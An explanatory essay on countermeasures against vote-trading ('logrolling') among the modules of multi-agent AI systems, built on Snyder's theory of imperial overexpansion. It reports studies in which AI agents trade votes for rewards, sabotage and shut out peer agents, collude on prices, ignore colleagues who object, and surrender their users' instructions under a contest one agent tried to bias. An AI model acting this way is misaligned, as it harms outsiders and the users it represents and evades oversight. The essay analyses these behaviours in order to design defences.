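# Countermeasures against internal logrolling in composite AI systems

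## Logrolling, overexpansion and AI systems made of several parts

Internal logrolling is the trading of support between the parts of an AI system. Each part backs a plan it would otherwise oppose in return for support for a plan of its own. The system can then adopt aggressive plans that most of its parts would reject if they considered each plan separately, because much of the burden falls on parts and people outside the deal. The idea comes from political science, mainly from Jack Snyder's *Myths of Empire* (1991), which argues that the great powers of the industrial age so often expanded to their own harm because of bargains among domestic interest groups. Snyder's account suggests breaking up the small circle of interests that controls policy, giving weight to the many people who bear the burden of its plans, and exposing the false claims that justify those plans. Countermeasures against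 internal logrolling apply these remedies, by analogy, to the design of AI systems.

### How logrolling works

A legislator who wants a harbour for her town but lacks the votes may promise to support a colleague's railway if he supports the harbour. Both measures then pass, even if a majority dislikes each of them. *Revealing the Anatomy of Vote Trading* (2016) notes that the traders do not vote sincerely and are keen to keep the deal secret, so researchers cannot observe it directly. The economists Casella and Macé (2020) nevertheless describe the practice as well documented in the US Congress and among the member states of international organisations.

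Majority rule ignores how strongly voters feel, so two who care deeply can lose to three who barely care, as Jones (2024) points out in *Equilibria and Group Welfare in Vote Trading Systems*. Trading votes is appealing because it lets voters give up influence on matters they think minor and gain it on matters they think major. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, who began the modern study of vote trading in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), were optimistic about the results. Their chapter *Simple Majority Voting* also suggests that earlier theorists neglected voting rules because they tacitly assumed that participants in collective decisions pursue the public interest.

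A trade changes the outcome for everybody, but only the traders agree to it. Casella and Macé's fuller review, *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?* (2020), describes the classic demonstration of this problem, which William Riker and Steven Brams published in 1973. Three voters face six proposals. Each voter values four of them at 2 or 3 each and the other two at −4 each. Every proposal has exactly one opponent, so without trading all six pass and each voter ends with a total of 2.

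Now voters 2 and 3 swap votes so that each can defeat one proposal it dislikes. Both traders rise from 2 to 4, and voter 1, who liked both of the defeated proposals, falls from 2 to −4. Voter 1 then makes a similar swap with voter 2, and another with voter 3. Each swap raises the two traders' totals by 2 and lowers the third voter's by 6. After three swaps, all six proposals have failed and every voter is at 0, down from 2 before the trading began. The arithmetic is the same as in the harbour and railway trades, although those were made to pass proposals rather than block them.

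The example proves that trading can hurt everyone, which leaves open how often it does harm. Jones approached that question with a model in which, as a rule, eleven voters decide two issues. Each voter values each issue somewhere between −1 and 1, and nobody knows a trading partner's preferences. For a voter who gives away a vote on issue 2 to gain one on issue 1, the trade has an expected value of

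2|u₁| · P(A) · P(C given A) − 2|u₂| · P(B) · P(D given B)

Here u₁ and u₂ are the values the voter puts on the two issues. A is the event that the partners disagree on issue 1, and C is the event that the gained vote decides it. B is the event that they disagree on issue 2, and D is the event that the surrendered vote decides it. The factor 2 appears because reversing a decision turns a loss of u into a gain of u. The expression omits what the other nine voters gain or lose by the trade; they affect it only through the chance that a traded vote is decisive. Jones found that trades typically lower the group's total welfare because they override majority rule, though for some distributions of preferences trading adds a great deal of value.

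### Snyder's account of overexpansion

In *Imperial Temptations*, Snyder (2003) uses "empire" broadly to mean a powerful state that uses force to extend its influence past the point where the costs begin to rise sharply. *Myths of Empire* explains why states with so much to lose would go past that point. In its account, the most direct cause is a belief that the state can be safe only by expanding, and that belief began as a justification for the policies of a domestic coalition.

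The coalition forms among concentrated interests, meaning groups with enough at stake in one policy to organise for it: an industry, an army, a navy, a colonial bureaucracy. Each gains from some form of conquest, arms spending or economic self-sufficiency, and bears only a small part of the burden on the nation. None of them can count on getting its programme adopted alone, but together they can if each member gets what it wants, so the programmes accumulate. Robert Kelly, a political scientist, writes in his summary of the book, *China & Snyder’s “Myths of Empire” (1)*, that none of the groups really wanted a war, but their combined belligerent preferences produced a fiercer nationalism than any of them had wanted or expected.

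Such a coalition can hardly defend its policy in public by listing who gets what, so it needs a reason that appeals to everyone, such as national survival. It justifies its plans with strategic myths, which are false general claims that aggression brings security. A familiar example is the warning that if one outpost is lost, the rest will fall like dominoes. The interest groups spread these myths, as do the statesmen who have to reconcile the groups' competing programmes. After a while, people who gain nothing from the policy repeat them too. Snyder writes that Kaiser Wilhelm's ministers knew they were manipulating the public, but their audiences believed what they heard. Another political scientist, Stephen Van Evera, called this process "blowback". It makes the policy hard to reverse, because by then even the elites who began the bargain may believe the myths.

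The links are easiest to see in Germany before 1914. The country industrialised late and fast, under state direction, and its heavy industry and armed forces grew close to the government. Historians often call the central bargain "iron and rye". Heavy industry got a battle fleet, and eastern landowners, who had little use for ships, got tariffs on imported grain. The fleet alarmed Britain and the tariffs hurt Russian exporters, while the army planned a quick offensive against France. Each programme thus made a different enemy, and no member of the coalition had set out to face all three at once.

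Snyder adds evidence on how the coalition protected itself. The directors of the Krupp steelworks subsidised the Navy League, which agitated for the fleet. The army and navy kept secret the internal documents that exposed serious gaps in their offensive plans, so civilians lacked the information to criticise those plans. When France, Russia and Britain drew together, German leaders tried to split them by threatening France over Morocco, but Britain stood by France and the alliance grew tighter. During the war, Germany tried to break the encirclement with unrestricted submarine attacks, which instead brought in the United States.

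Other great powers also overreached, but most recovered. Snyder attributes the difference to the type of political system, which Kelly connects to the timing of industrialisation. Germany and Japan, the late developers, had cartelised systems, in which a few concentrated interests jointly controlled policy. Britain and the United States industrialised early and more gradually, fewer giant combines grew up around the state, and their democratic systems gave more room to diffuse interests. A diffuse interest, such as taxpayers' interest in avoiding a distant war, is spread across so many people that no one has much reason to defend it. The Soviet Union developed so late that the state ran industry itself, under a unitary leadership strong enough to discipline its factions.

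The record fits the scheme fairly well. Around 1900 Britain found its isolation too burdensome and repaired relations with France and Russia, and the United States pulled back after Vietnam. According to Snyder, the Soviet leadership retreated when events disproved its picture of its opponent, whereas the Germans and Japanese pushed on. But neither democracy nor concentrated power makes a state immune. Britain and France, both democracies, nearly fought in 1898 over the fear that French explorers at Fashoda would dam the Nile. Napoleon, who had no cartel to satisfy, exaggerated foreign threats to rally support for himself. Concentrating power removes the need for trades among factions, but the state is still exposed to the errors and ambitions of whoever holds that power.

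### Remedies and objections

Snyder closes the book with a chapter named *Overexpansion: Origins and Antidotes*. The three remedies named at the outset are best taken as inferences from his diagnosis, each undoing one link in the causal chain. If a few concentrated interests can settle policy among themselves, one can break up the cartel. If the burden falls on people too scattered to resist, one can give them more power. If a false claim about security holds the coalition together, one can test that claim in front of people who do not benefit from it. Snyder's own advice in *Imperial Temptations* is close to the third remedy. He asks for scepticism towards any argument that expansion or preventive war will bring security. He also recommends that strong states lead by consensus, which open political institutions make easier because they make a state a trustworthy partner in a bargain.

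The second remedy carries a risk. Snyder (2012) argues in *Realist-Liberal Divide?* that mature democracies learn fairly quickly to pull back from overexpansion, but that moving from autocracy to full democracy raises the risk of violent mass politics where conditions for democracy are poor. Kelly places the cartelised state in this middle position, with enough democracy for interest groups to compete but too little for the general public to outweigh them. Giving a few more groups a voice could therefore make matters worse if it only adds members to the logroll.

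Critics have raised several objections to the theory. Kelly thinks it has almost too many moving parts, and his own diagram of it has seven arrows, from late development to crushing defeat. If each arrow had a 90% chance of holding, independently of the rest, the whole sequence would have about a 48% chance of occurring. This weakens the theory as a complete explanation of the world wars more than it weakens the step that matters for AI, from separate interests to a joint programme. The theory of vote trading supports that step without relying on coal, steel or the date of industrialisation.

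The evidence is also narrow. Snyder studied five states, only one of them non-Western, and he acknowledges that the theory does not explain empires before the industrial age. Kelly's answer is to test it on a new case, China, where it would have to predict events rather than explain past ones. AI systems differ even more from the states Snyder studied, and no reply resolves that problem. The theory can suggest what to look for in a group of software agents, but it is not evidence that they behave as it describes.

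Realists, who explain foreign policy mainly by the pressures that states put on one another, object that expansion may have been a reasonable response to real danger. *Is realism dead?* (Kapstein, 1995) refers to a critique of Snyder by Fareed Zakaria and to histories of Japan's economic dependence and the military strategy tied to it. A country that must import its oil has a motive for conquest even without logrolling. Snyder replies that Japan was still not self-sufficient after each advance, and that a civilian planning board set out the contradictions in the militarists' case at the time, but its experts lost their posts. This is good evidence that the policy rested on poor reasoning and that powerful people protected it from criticism. It is weaker evidence that logrolling caused the policy, since a single dominant army could also have dismissed the experts.

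### What a composite AI system is

A composite AI system is one whose actions result from several parts that propose, bargain, vote or approve. A module is one of these parts, with its own task or objective. A module is an agent if it is a language model that acts through tools such as a code editor or a purchasing account. A module gains from a plan when the plan raises the module's score on its objective or advances its task. The argument does not require modules to have feelings or ambitions.

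Many composite AI systems have an orchestrator, usually a language model, which splits a job into pieces, assigns each piece to a subagent and combines the results. This gives the system a central authority, much like Snyder's unitary system. The resemblance is strongest when the orchestrator checks each subagent's proposal against the original task, because it can then refuse the bad ones. An orchestrator that merely merges the proposals, granting every subagent some of what it proposed, acts like the German statesmen who kept their coalition together by accommodating all of its members.

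In other systems the agents are peers that share a resource. Several coding agents may work on one codebase and approve each other's changes before these take effect, or agents for different departments may have to agree on how to divide a shared budget. Each agent needs approval for its own proposals and can approve those of others, which is all that a logroll requires. For example, one coding agent might approve a risky shortcut in another's work, and the other might then do the same for it. A small group of peers with large separate stakes most closely resembles the cartelised system. Experiments can test whether language models return favours. *NomicLaw* (2025), a study in which they propose and vote on rules, measures how often an agent votes for one that earlier supported it.

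Formal models of coalitions among agents do not always capture the harm logrolling causes. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) models coalition formation as a hedonic game, in which each agent's preferences depend only on who belongs to its own coalition. That assumption is sensible for studying which agents work well together, but it leaves out logrolling's victims because it makes agents outside a coalition indifferent to what that coalition does. An analysis of internal logrolling has to include everyone harmed by a trade they did not agree to, whether they are other modules or people and systems outside. A plan's external cost is the harm it causes outside the composite system.

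### Where the analogy with states is weak

The operator of a composite AI system can copy, retrain, inspect and replace its modules, and each of these powers changes the problem of countering logrolling. Reformers in a state have less control over interest groups, which exist before the reformers arrive and can fight back. The Kaiser's government, for example, could not rewrite the navy's aims or run a second copy of the general staff for comparison.

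Retraining and replacement matter most. A module's stake in a plan comes from an objective or instruction that somebody wrote, so the operator can change that stake, whereas Snyder's reformers could only change the rules under which fixed interests competed. The operator can also replace a module without the revolution that removing an interest group from a state might require. But control over objectives can also lead to logrolling. If an operator rewards two modules for how many of their own proposals are approved, training may favour any habit that wins approval, including trading approvals, without anyone intending it.

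Deals between modules are easier to monitor than deals between legislators, who negotiate in private, because modules often exchange messages that the operator can store and search. But the messages may not reveal a deal. Two modules can learn to approve each other's plans without exchanging a promise, so a search for promises would find nothing.

Copying also weakens the analogy. Krupp and the Prussian landowners were different people with different property, whereas two modules may be copies of the same model under different instructions, with the same blind spots. They may agree on a bad plan because both make the same mistake, without any trade taking place. A remedy aimed at trades would not address the shared mistake.

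The great powers Snyder studied faced rivals that could form alliances against them, and this resistance, however late, signaled that the policy had failed. People harmed by an AI system's plan may have no comparable way to push back, or may not know which system harmed them. But unlike the great powers, a composite system normally has an owner and a legal order above it. Most of these differences make the remedies easier to apply to machines than to states, but only if the operator wants to apply them. An operator who also profits from the trade has little reason to use the power to retrain and replace.

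### The two-plan example

A small numerical example can be used to check what a given countermeasure would do. A company runs a composite AI system with three modules, sales, supply and reliability, and a plan goes ahead if two of them vote for it. The sales module proposes a campaign to take a rival's customers by promising faster deliveries than the system can safely guarantee. The supply module proposes to buy up a scarce component so that other firms cannot get it. Both plans are aggressive in that they seek a gain by taking something from others or exposing them to risk. The promised deliveries would burden the supply module with rush orders, and the hoarded stock would tie up money that the sales module could have used. Each plan would also strain the reliability module, which keeps operations running, and harm people outside the company, who have no vote.

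| | Sales plan | Supply plan | Both plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales module | +10 | −4 | +6 |
| Supply module | −4 | +10 | +6 |
| Reliability module | −8 | −8 | −16 |
| Three modules together | −2 | −2 | −4 |
| Outsiders | −5 | −5 | −10 |
| Total | −7 | −7 | −14 |

If each module votes according to its own payoff, each plan fails by two votes to one. If sales and supply agree to support each other, both plans pass by two votes to one. Each trader loses 4 on the other's plan and gains 10 on its own, for a net gain of 6. Reliability loses 16 and outsiders lose 10, so the total across everyone is 14 lower than if the modules had done nothing. Both traded votes are pivotal, meaning that each changes a result. Casella and Macé report that in any trade between two voters, at least one has nothing to gain unless both hand over a pivotal vote.

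The system adopts both plans, a programme that is no module's first choice and is more aggressive than either trader's first choice. The payoffs thus also reproduce, in miniature, the oddest part of Snyder's theory. The sales module does best if only its own plan passes (+10), does less well if both pass (+6), gets nothing if neither passes, and loses if only the supply plan passes (−4). The supply module ranks the outcomes the same way with the two plans swapped, and the reliability module does best if neither passes.

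Modules can logroll without promising each other anything. Casella and Macé distinguish explicit trades from implicit ones, in which someone bundles separate issues into a single vote so that all pass or all fail. If the two plans reach the modules as one quarterly programme, it is worth +6 to both sales and supply, and each can vote for it sincerely.

With these numbers the company's own modules lose 4 in total, so an operator who added up their payoffs would want to stop the trade out of self-interest. That safeguard disappears if reliability loses 5 from each plan instead of 8. Each plan still fails alone and the trade still passes both, but the three modules together now gain 2 while outsiders still lose 10. An operator who looks only at results inside the system would then see a success.

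The example simplifies in ways that favour the traders. Payoffs simply add up and are available to every module in advance, and outsiders absorb their losses without responding. In Snyder's cases the outsiders did respond, and the coalition's members were harmed along with everybody else. If retaliation by the rival firms reduced each trader's payoff by more than 6, sales and supply would also have been better off without the deal.

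## Telling harmful trades from compromise, collusion and shared error

The deal between sales and supply in the two-plan example does more harm than good, but banning every bargain between modules would also stop useful ones. Modules with different tasks have to settle their differences. Arthur Bentley, whom Casella and Macé quote, wrote in 1908 that logrolling simply is compromise, in the form every effective legislator knows. A countermeasure should target only harmful trades. It should also leave aside failures that merely look like logrolling, because breaking up trades won't fix harm that no trade caused.

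### A two-part test

A trade between two modules is harmful logrolling if it meets both of these conditions:

1. Neither module would back the other's plan without the return favour.
2. Non-parties, meaning everyone who bears a cost of the trade without having agreed to it, lose more than the traders gain.

The test is an inference from the theory of vote trading and does not come from Snyder. The deal in the two-plan example meets both conditions. Sales and supply would each vote against the other's plan without the deal, and their joint gain of 12 is less than the 26 needed to compensate everyone they harmed. Gains and losses are measured against what would have happened without the deal, and here neither plan would have passed.

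With these payoffs the traders gain 10 − 4 = 6 from each plan, so the trade is harmful whenever non-parties lose more than 6 per plan. Non-parties lose 13 per plan in the original example and 10 in the milder version, where reliability loses only 5 from each plan, so the trade is harmful in both.

An operator can test whether a module traded its vote by removing any chance of a return favour, which nobody can do with legislators. It can copy the sales module and show the copy only the supply plan, with no sales plan pending and no later vote in which the supply module could reciprocate. If the copy votes no, the original probably voted yes because of the deal. The check can miss a trade if training has given the module a general habit of approving other modules' plans, because the copy would then approve even with nothing on offer. The operator should therefore also compare each vote with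 the module's own payoff. A yes vote for a plan that lowers the module's payoff by 4 needs an explanation, though the explanation may be a mistake or deference to another module.

*Colosseum* (2026), a framework for auditing groups of agents that are supposed to cooperate, uses similar reasoning to detect collusion. It treats agents as colluding when they coordinate on a secondary objective that differs from the group's. An auditor states the group's objective explicitly, then uses the agents' chosen actions to calculate what would have happened if some of them had acted differently. This is close to measuring the net harm of a trade, but the result depends on whose losses the objective includes. If the objective is the sum of the three modules' payoffs, the milder trade raises it by 2 and the audit does not flag it. An audit can detect the outsiders' loss of 10 only if the objective includes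 that loss.

One can object to adding up gains and losses. If a trade brings the traders a total gain of 12 and a single outsider a loss of 11, the test does not count it as harmful, yet the outsider has good reason to complain. Casella and Macé make the related point about voting that the right measure of welfare depends on a society's aims, and that a society that wants to protect minorities needs a measure other than total utility. The test identifies only trades that are bad on balance, and an operator may have legal or moral reasons to refuse others.

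### Four cases the test has to separate

Suppose the sales module lowers its delivery promise until the supply module can meet it without rush orders. The revised plan might be worth +5 to sales, +1 to supply, −1 to reliability and 0 to outsiders. It passes by two votes to one, and supply votes for it because of what it now contains. This is an honest compromise because the bargaining changed the plan until another module could accept it. In a logroll, the sponsor leaves the plan unchanged and wins support by offering other modules something in return for their votes. Many real bargains do some of both, as when supply accepts a plan that is still slightly too ambitious because sales has promised to be flexible next time. In such cases, whether non-parties lose more than the traders gain matters more than what the bargain is called.

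A price cartel involves an exchange too, since each firm refrains from undercutting the others on condition that they do the same. But each firm likes its rivals' high prices, which make it easier to sell its own goods, and would welcome them without any favour in return. The only thing it dislikes is its own restraint. Customers typically lose more than the firms gain, because they pay more and some stop buying. A cartel can therefore do net harm without being a logroll, and AI agents form cartels readily: in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), competing sellers with a private channel agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Voting on each plan separately, which might disrupt a logroll, would do little against agents that all want the same thing. (Snyder's cartelised states are closer to logrolls than to price cartels, since their leading interests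 wanted different things.)

Copies of one model that make the same mistake back each other's plans sincerely, so there is no return favour to find. Anthropic gives several examples of such uniformity. In one run, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time chose the same name for a code branch. In another, agents submitting jobs through a system with limited bandwidth sent 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. The agents did not need to conspire to flood the system, because each had hit on the same way of getting its own jobs through. An operator could reduce the risk of shared mistakes by using different models.

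Finally, a duty can disappear when an orchestrator or manager splits up a task. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of coding agents that built a news recommender meant to maximise views while limiting misinformation. One agent wrote documentation that listed minimising misinformation as a goal. Another wrote the ranking code, which put the articles with the highest misinformation scores first. Neither saw the other's work, and no agent did another a favour, but readers were worse off. Misinformation made up 88% of the top 50 recommendations, against 20% in a run where a single agent did the whole job.

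### When trading votes helps

Some trades are worth having. Suppose each plan in the two-plan example costs reliability 1 instead of 8 and outsiders 1 instead of 5:

| | Sales plan | Supply plan | Both plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales module | +10 | −4 | +6 |
| Supply module | −4 | +10 | +6 |
| Reliability module | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Outsiders | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Total | +4 | +4 | +8 |

Each plan still fails by two votes to one, although each would do more good than harm. Majority rule gives reliability's objection, worth 1, the same weight as the sponsor's gain of 10. If sales and supply trade votes, both plans pass and the total rises by 8. The traders could compensate everyone else out of their gain of 12 and keep 8. An operator who forbids all trades gives up this benefit, even when the ban works perfectly.

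Casella and Macé describe a purer case, in which every voter gains. There are N voters and N proposals. Each proposal brings a large benefit H to one voter and imposes a small cost C on each of the others. Every proposal fails alone, but all the voters are better off if all the proposals pass, provided that

H > (N − 1) · C

The two-plan example meets this condition if the reliability module also has its own plan on the same terms, since 10 is more than 2 × 4. Each module gains 2 when all three plans pass, so none has a reason to object. But if outsiders lose 5 from each plan, as in the original example, they lose 15 in total while the modules together gain 6. Agreement among all the modules is therefore weak evidence that a package is harmless.

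Majority preference is not a reliable guide either, because it can be circular. In the original two-plan example, one majority (sales and supply) prefers adopting both plans to adopting neither. A second (supply and reliability) prefers adopting neither to adopting only the sales plan. A third (sales and reliability) prefers adopting only the sales plan to adopting both.

Gordon Tullock hoped that vote trading would solve this kind of problem. He argued that if some outcome could beat every other in a straight majority vote, trading would reach it. Casella and Macé explain why trading adds nothing here, at least when each voter's view of one issue does not depend on how the others are decided. If an outcome settles some issue against the majority's wishes, a majority would prefer the same outcome with that issue reversed. The only outcome that could beat all others is therefore the one that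 majority rule produces before anybody trades.

#### The paradox of vote trading

The example by Riker and Brams, in which three swaps took every voter from 2 down to 0, also shows why sensible voters would make such trades. Each swap takes more from the third voter than the two traders gain, so each is harmful by the two-part test. Yet nobody does better by staying out, since the first swap leaves voter 1 at −4, and voter 1 gets back to 0 only by making swaps of its own. All three voters would gain from an agreement not to trade, but each pair can gain by breaking it.

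Casella and Macé point out that the trading can also end differently, because voters 2 and 3 could trade with each other again after the first swap. Their payoff table implies that voters 2 and 3 would then have 5 each and voter 1 would have −8. This result is stable because no further trade would benefit all its participants. The total has fallen from 6 to 2, and voter 1 bears the entire loss. Snyder's cartelised system resembles this lasting partnership more than it resembles the round of swaps that leaves everyone worse off.

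Stability is therefore weak evidence that a deal is acceptable. Alessandra Casella and Thomas Palfrey proved that if groups of any size may trade, some sequence of trades always leads to a stable result, and that nobody can improve on such a result without making someone else worse off. The outcome of 5, 5 and −8 fits that description. More capable modules with greater foresight would not necessarily reach a better outcome. In the model of farsighted voters that Casella and Macé review, sometimes no sequence of trades leads to a stable result.

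#### Bundles and the person who makes them

Whoever decides how to package proposals can produce a similar loss even if no voter offers a deal. Casella and Macé give an example from Odilon Câmara and Jon Eguia. Three voters each sponsor a proposal worth +3 to its sponsor and −2 to each of the others. Each proposal fails alone. A package of all three also fails, because every voter would lose 1.

An agenda setter who wants all three proposals to pass can cut each one in half and combine the halves into three bills, each containing halves of two different proposals. Every bill gives two voters +0.5 and the third −2, so it passes by two votes to one. Once all three bills pass, the proposals have passed in full and each voter has lost 1. Each bill is a harmful trade because the two voters who approve it gain 1 together while the third loses 2, and each of the two would reject the other sponsor's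 half if it came up alone. The agenda setter has arranged these trades on the voters' behalf. An orchestrator that splits and combines its subagents' plans has the same power and could use it by accident.

#### How often trades do good

Casella and Macé conclude that trading votes for other votes or for money is typically inefficient, and that it reliably raises welfare only under strong assumptions. They find more promise in rules that let each voter shift votes between decisions without trading with anyone else.

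Jones calculates what share of the trades that voters would offer has a positive expected value for the whole group. This share depends heavily on how strongly voters feel. About 24.5% of trades help the group in a committee where most voters are close to indifferent, compared with none where most voters feel strongly. Jones also constructed a lopsided distribution of preferences in which about 95% of trades help, but the advantage shrinks once everybody is allowed to trade. For a more realistic case, he used survey data on American voters' views about economic inequality and government regulation, and found that about 38.5% of trades between such voters would benefit the group.

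The pattern arises because a trade overrides a majority, which does little harm only if most of that majority has little at stake. Cutting reliability's loss from 8 to 1, and the outsiders' from 5 to 1, made the two-plan trade beneficial for the same reason. Jones's committees include everyone affected, but an AI system's plans can also harm people with no vote, and counting their losses would lower the share of beneficial trades. An operator therefore has grounds to be suspicious of trades between modules, but should allow exceptions where the harm to others is demonstrably small.

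The number of trades is a poor measure of the damage. In Casella and Palfrey's laboratory experiment with human voters, a large share of trades involved votes that changed no result. Participants liked to collect extra votes on the proposals they cared about. A monitor that counted every such swap between modules as harmful would raise many false alarms.

### What experiments with AI agents have found

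Researchers have seen AI agents offer rewards for votes, reciprocate votes and ignore colleagues who object. None of these results is a complete case of internal logrolling, because each shows either a trade or clear harm, but not both.

#### Offers and returned votes

*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest trades. Five agents repeatedly decide how much to pay into a common pool. Every five rounds they elect a manager, who can reward or punish the others, and candidates can privately offer voters a deal. When the manager was unpaid, only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen Plus offered deals, at rates of 20 and 12 per 100 agent-rounds (one agent playing one round). With a salary of 5 tokens a round, their rates rose to 23.8 and 26, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Grok 3 also offered deals, at rates between 1.4 and 7.2. GPT-4o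 offered none in either condition.

These agents promised rewards in return for votes, rather than exchanging support between plans. It is also unclear whether these deals harmed anyone else. Groups run by Claude managers, who bargained a great deal, were among the highest earners, and Seyedin and colleagues acknowledge that an outsider can hardly tell good management from corruption in such deals. The two sides fulfilled only 18% of the deals that the researchers could trace from vote to reward. The study ran each condition five times and gives no measure of variation, so the small differences between models may be noise.

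An agent may offer help without seeking a concession. In *Trilemma* (2026), agents representing different employees negotiate over who has to take on an unwanted task. *Trilemma* sorts 81 exchanges in which an agent running on Qwen3.8-Flash offered something in return, based on the reasoning that came before the offer. Some agents had already decided to refuse and offered help as a consolation to whoever got the task. Others wrote that they would owe a colleague one, but nothing in their reasoning suggested that they meant it. Only the offers that the paper calls strategic were meant to make the other side give way. A search for promises in the modules' messages would find all three kinds of offer.

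The strategic offers also show that a trade can burden the people an agent represents. Agents were only supposed to settle who took the task, but they offered their employees' future work as an incentive. The employee who would have to do that work had not agreed to the offer, so she is a non-party even though the agent was supposed to represent her.

*NomicLaw* measures votes instead of offers. Its agents respond to a legal problem, such as a collision involving a self-driving car, by each proposing a rule, arguing for it and voting for one proposal, which may be their own. A winning proposal earns its author 10 points and a tie earns 5. The game lasts five rounds, and everyone can see all earlier votes. The study's reciprocity index is

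(votes returned to an agent that gave its support in the previous round) ÷ (opportunities to return such a vote)

The index averaged 0.16 in groups of ten different models and 0.45 in groups of five copies of the same model. Some of that difference comes from group size, because an agent voting at random would return a given vote one time in ten in the larger groups and one time in five in the smaller ones. Both averages are above chance, and the average for the copies is further above it.

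Even so, the index does not show that the agents traded votes. Copies of one model also kept the same vote from one round to the next 57% of the time, compared with 28% in mixed groups. Two agents that liked each other's proposals and kept voting the same way would look like trading partners. Evidence of a trade would have to show that an agent voted for a rule it would otherwise have rejected, and *NomicLaw* gives its agents no separate stake in the content of the rules. Fischbacher and Schudy's experiments with people, which Casella and Macé review, come closer to showing this. Some participants voted against their own interest on someone else's issue in the hope of later repayment.

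A more worrying pattern appears in *LLM Economist* (2025), a simulation in which agents elect one of themselves to set taxes. In one run with three agents, two repeatedly voted each other into office, and the third ended up about 25% worse off than the other two. This resembles the lasting partnership between voters 2 and 3 in the paradox of vote trading, which the victim also cannot break. But two agents with similar incomes might also vote for each other because they want the same taxes. The published result does not show which happened, and it comes from a single example with a small model.

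A majority can exploit a minority without exchanging favours. Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, reports games in which GPT-4.1 played representatives of three groups voting on a single offer. Under majority rule, 15 of 24 offers passed, and all 15 left some group worse off. If an offer benefits two of the groups, their representatives can support it out of self-interest, so a rule against trading votes would not protect the third.

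#### Agents with conflicting orders

Anthropic's post also describes what happens when agents receive incompatible instructions. Three copies of the same Claude model each had to rewrite one shared program in a different programming language. None knew at the start that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 of these episodes for each model it tested, giving the agents four hours in each to respond to one another.

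The agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other's work. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one agent shutting the others out or never reached a settlement. With Mythos 5, a more capable model, 98% of runs ended in a truce that all three agents accepted, although in some of these runs one agent first won by force and then gave up its advantage. In many of the successful runs across models, the agents explained the conflict and asked a human to step in.

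A truce of this kind is a bargain, since each agent stops on the understanding that the others will too. It is not a logroll, because the agents do not help each other carry out separate plans. It is probably also good for those outside the bargain, because it ends a fight that was damaging a program other people needed. Asking a human to decide is better still, because it returns the choice to someone with the authority to make it.

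In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to hold a performance contest between the languages and let the winner take over the program. The losing agents kept their word and abandoned their users' instructions. The agent working in Rust had looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust. Only one language could win, so at least two users would have been disappointed in any case. But their agents gave up the users' claims under a procedure that the users had never seen and that one contestant had tried to bias. The agents reached a compromise, but they exceeded their authority in doing so. A ban on trading favours would not cover this case, so the useful safeguard is a rule about which concessions an agent may make without asking.

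#### Organisations that behave worse than their members

Shen and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that a group of agents can do harm that a single agent would avoid. They gave 12 tasks to both single agents and organisations of agents running on the same model. In ten of the tasks, a consultancy had to advise a client whose goals created an incentive for misconduct, such as a bank that earned most from poor borrowers who kept extending their loans. The researchers based these ten tasks on US federal agencies' cases against real companies. The other two tasks were the news recommender and a system for deciding which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis on a limited budget.

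With Claude Opus 4.1, the organisations served the business goal better than single agents did but behaved less ethically. AI graders scored the consultancy proposals for ethics from 1 to 7, using a rubric adapted from the published principles on which Anthropic trains Claude. Single agents scored 2.92 points higher on average, partly because they refused the job more often and refusals received the top score. With all refusals removed, the gap was 2.27 points. Human raters who did not know which system had written each proposal also judged the single agents' work more ethical, by 0.72 to 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1.

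The transcripts suggest how this happened. Agents with a broad role in the consultancy raised ethical concerns, while those with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, mostly did not consider them. When an agent objected or refused to take part, the others ignored its emails and then stopped writing to it. The final proposal therefore drew mainly on the agents that were willing to continue.

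Shen and colleagues attribute these exclusions to agents concentrating on their own assignments, not to any exchange of support, and the agents in the consultancy all worked towards one goal. The result still resembles a coalition shutting out its critics, as the Japanese militarists did with the civilian planners. In the recommender task, one agent asked a colleague to approve a method that maximised misinformation, and the colleague agreed, although it had written a more balanced method itself. The researchers attribute this to deference, and the colleague got nothing in return, but a monitor looking for logrolls would flag the approval because it contradicts the approver's own work.

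The problem is not an inevitable result of putting agents in a group. Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment with the newer Claude Opus 4.5 and measured the ethics gap on a scale from 0 to 1:

| | Gap with Opus 4.1 | Gap with Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommender | 0.142 | 0.142 |

The gap nearly closed in two of the three settings. In the third, the news recommender, single agents and organisations improved by the same amount, so the gap remained. The gap was largely absent in the two GPT models the researchers tried, but this is not entirely reassuring. GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics both alone and in an organisation, and GPT-5-mini's organisations struggled with basics such as sending correctly formatted emails.

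Shen and colleagues observe that agents tended to drop any requirement missing from the instructions for their own part of the job. The natural remedy is to write the duty to outsiders into every subtask and ensure that objections reach someone who can act on them. Rules against trading support would not have helped the bank's borrowers, because the agents in the consultancy had nothing to trade.

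## Making trades between modules harder to strike and keep

When modules do have something to trade, their deal is vulnerable because one of them has to vote first. Suppose the modules in the two-plan example vote on the sales plan on Monday and on the supply plan on Tuesday. If supply keeps its promise on Monday, the sales plan passes and sales gains 10. On Tuesday, sales loses 4 by keeping its own promise and nothing by breaking it, so it has a reason to break it. A supply module that foresees this votes no on Monday, and the trade doesn't happen.

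The deal still fails if both votes are held at the same time, as long as each plan has its own vote. The table lists the payoff to sales first and the payoff to supply second.

| | Supply keeps the deal | Supply breaks the deal |
|---|---|---|
| Sales keeps the deal | +6, +6 | −4, +10 |
| Sales breaks the deal | +10, −4 | 0, 0 |

Each module gains 4 by breaking the deal, whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and game theorists usually regret the outcome because both players would prefer to cooperate. Here the outcome is welcome because it spares reliability a loss of 16 and outsiders a loss of 10. The design counterpart of breaking up Snyder's cartels is therefore fairly modest, since the operator only has to keep the modules in this dilemma by removing anything that would let them escape it.

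### What holds a trade together

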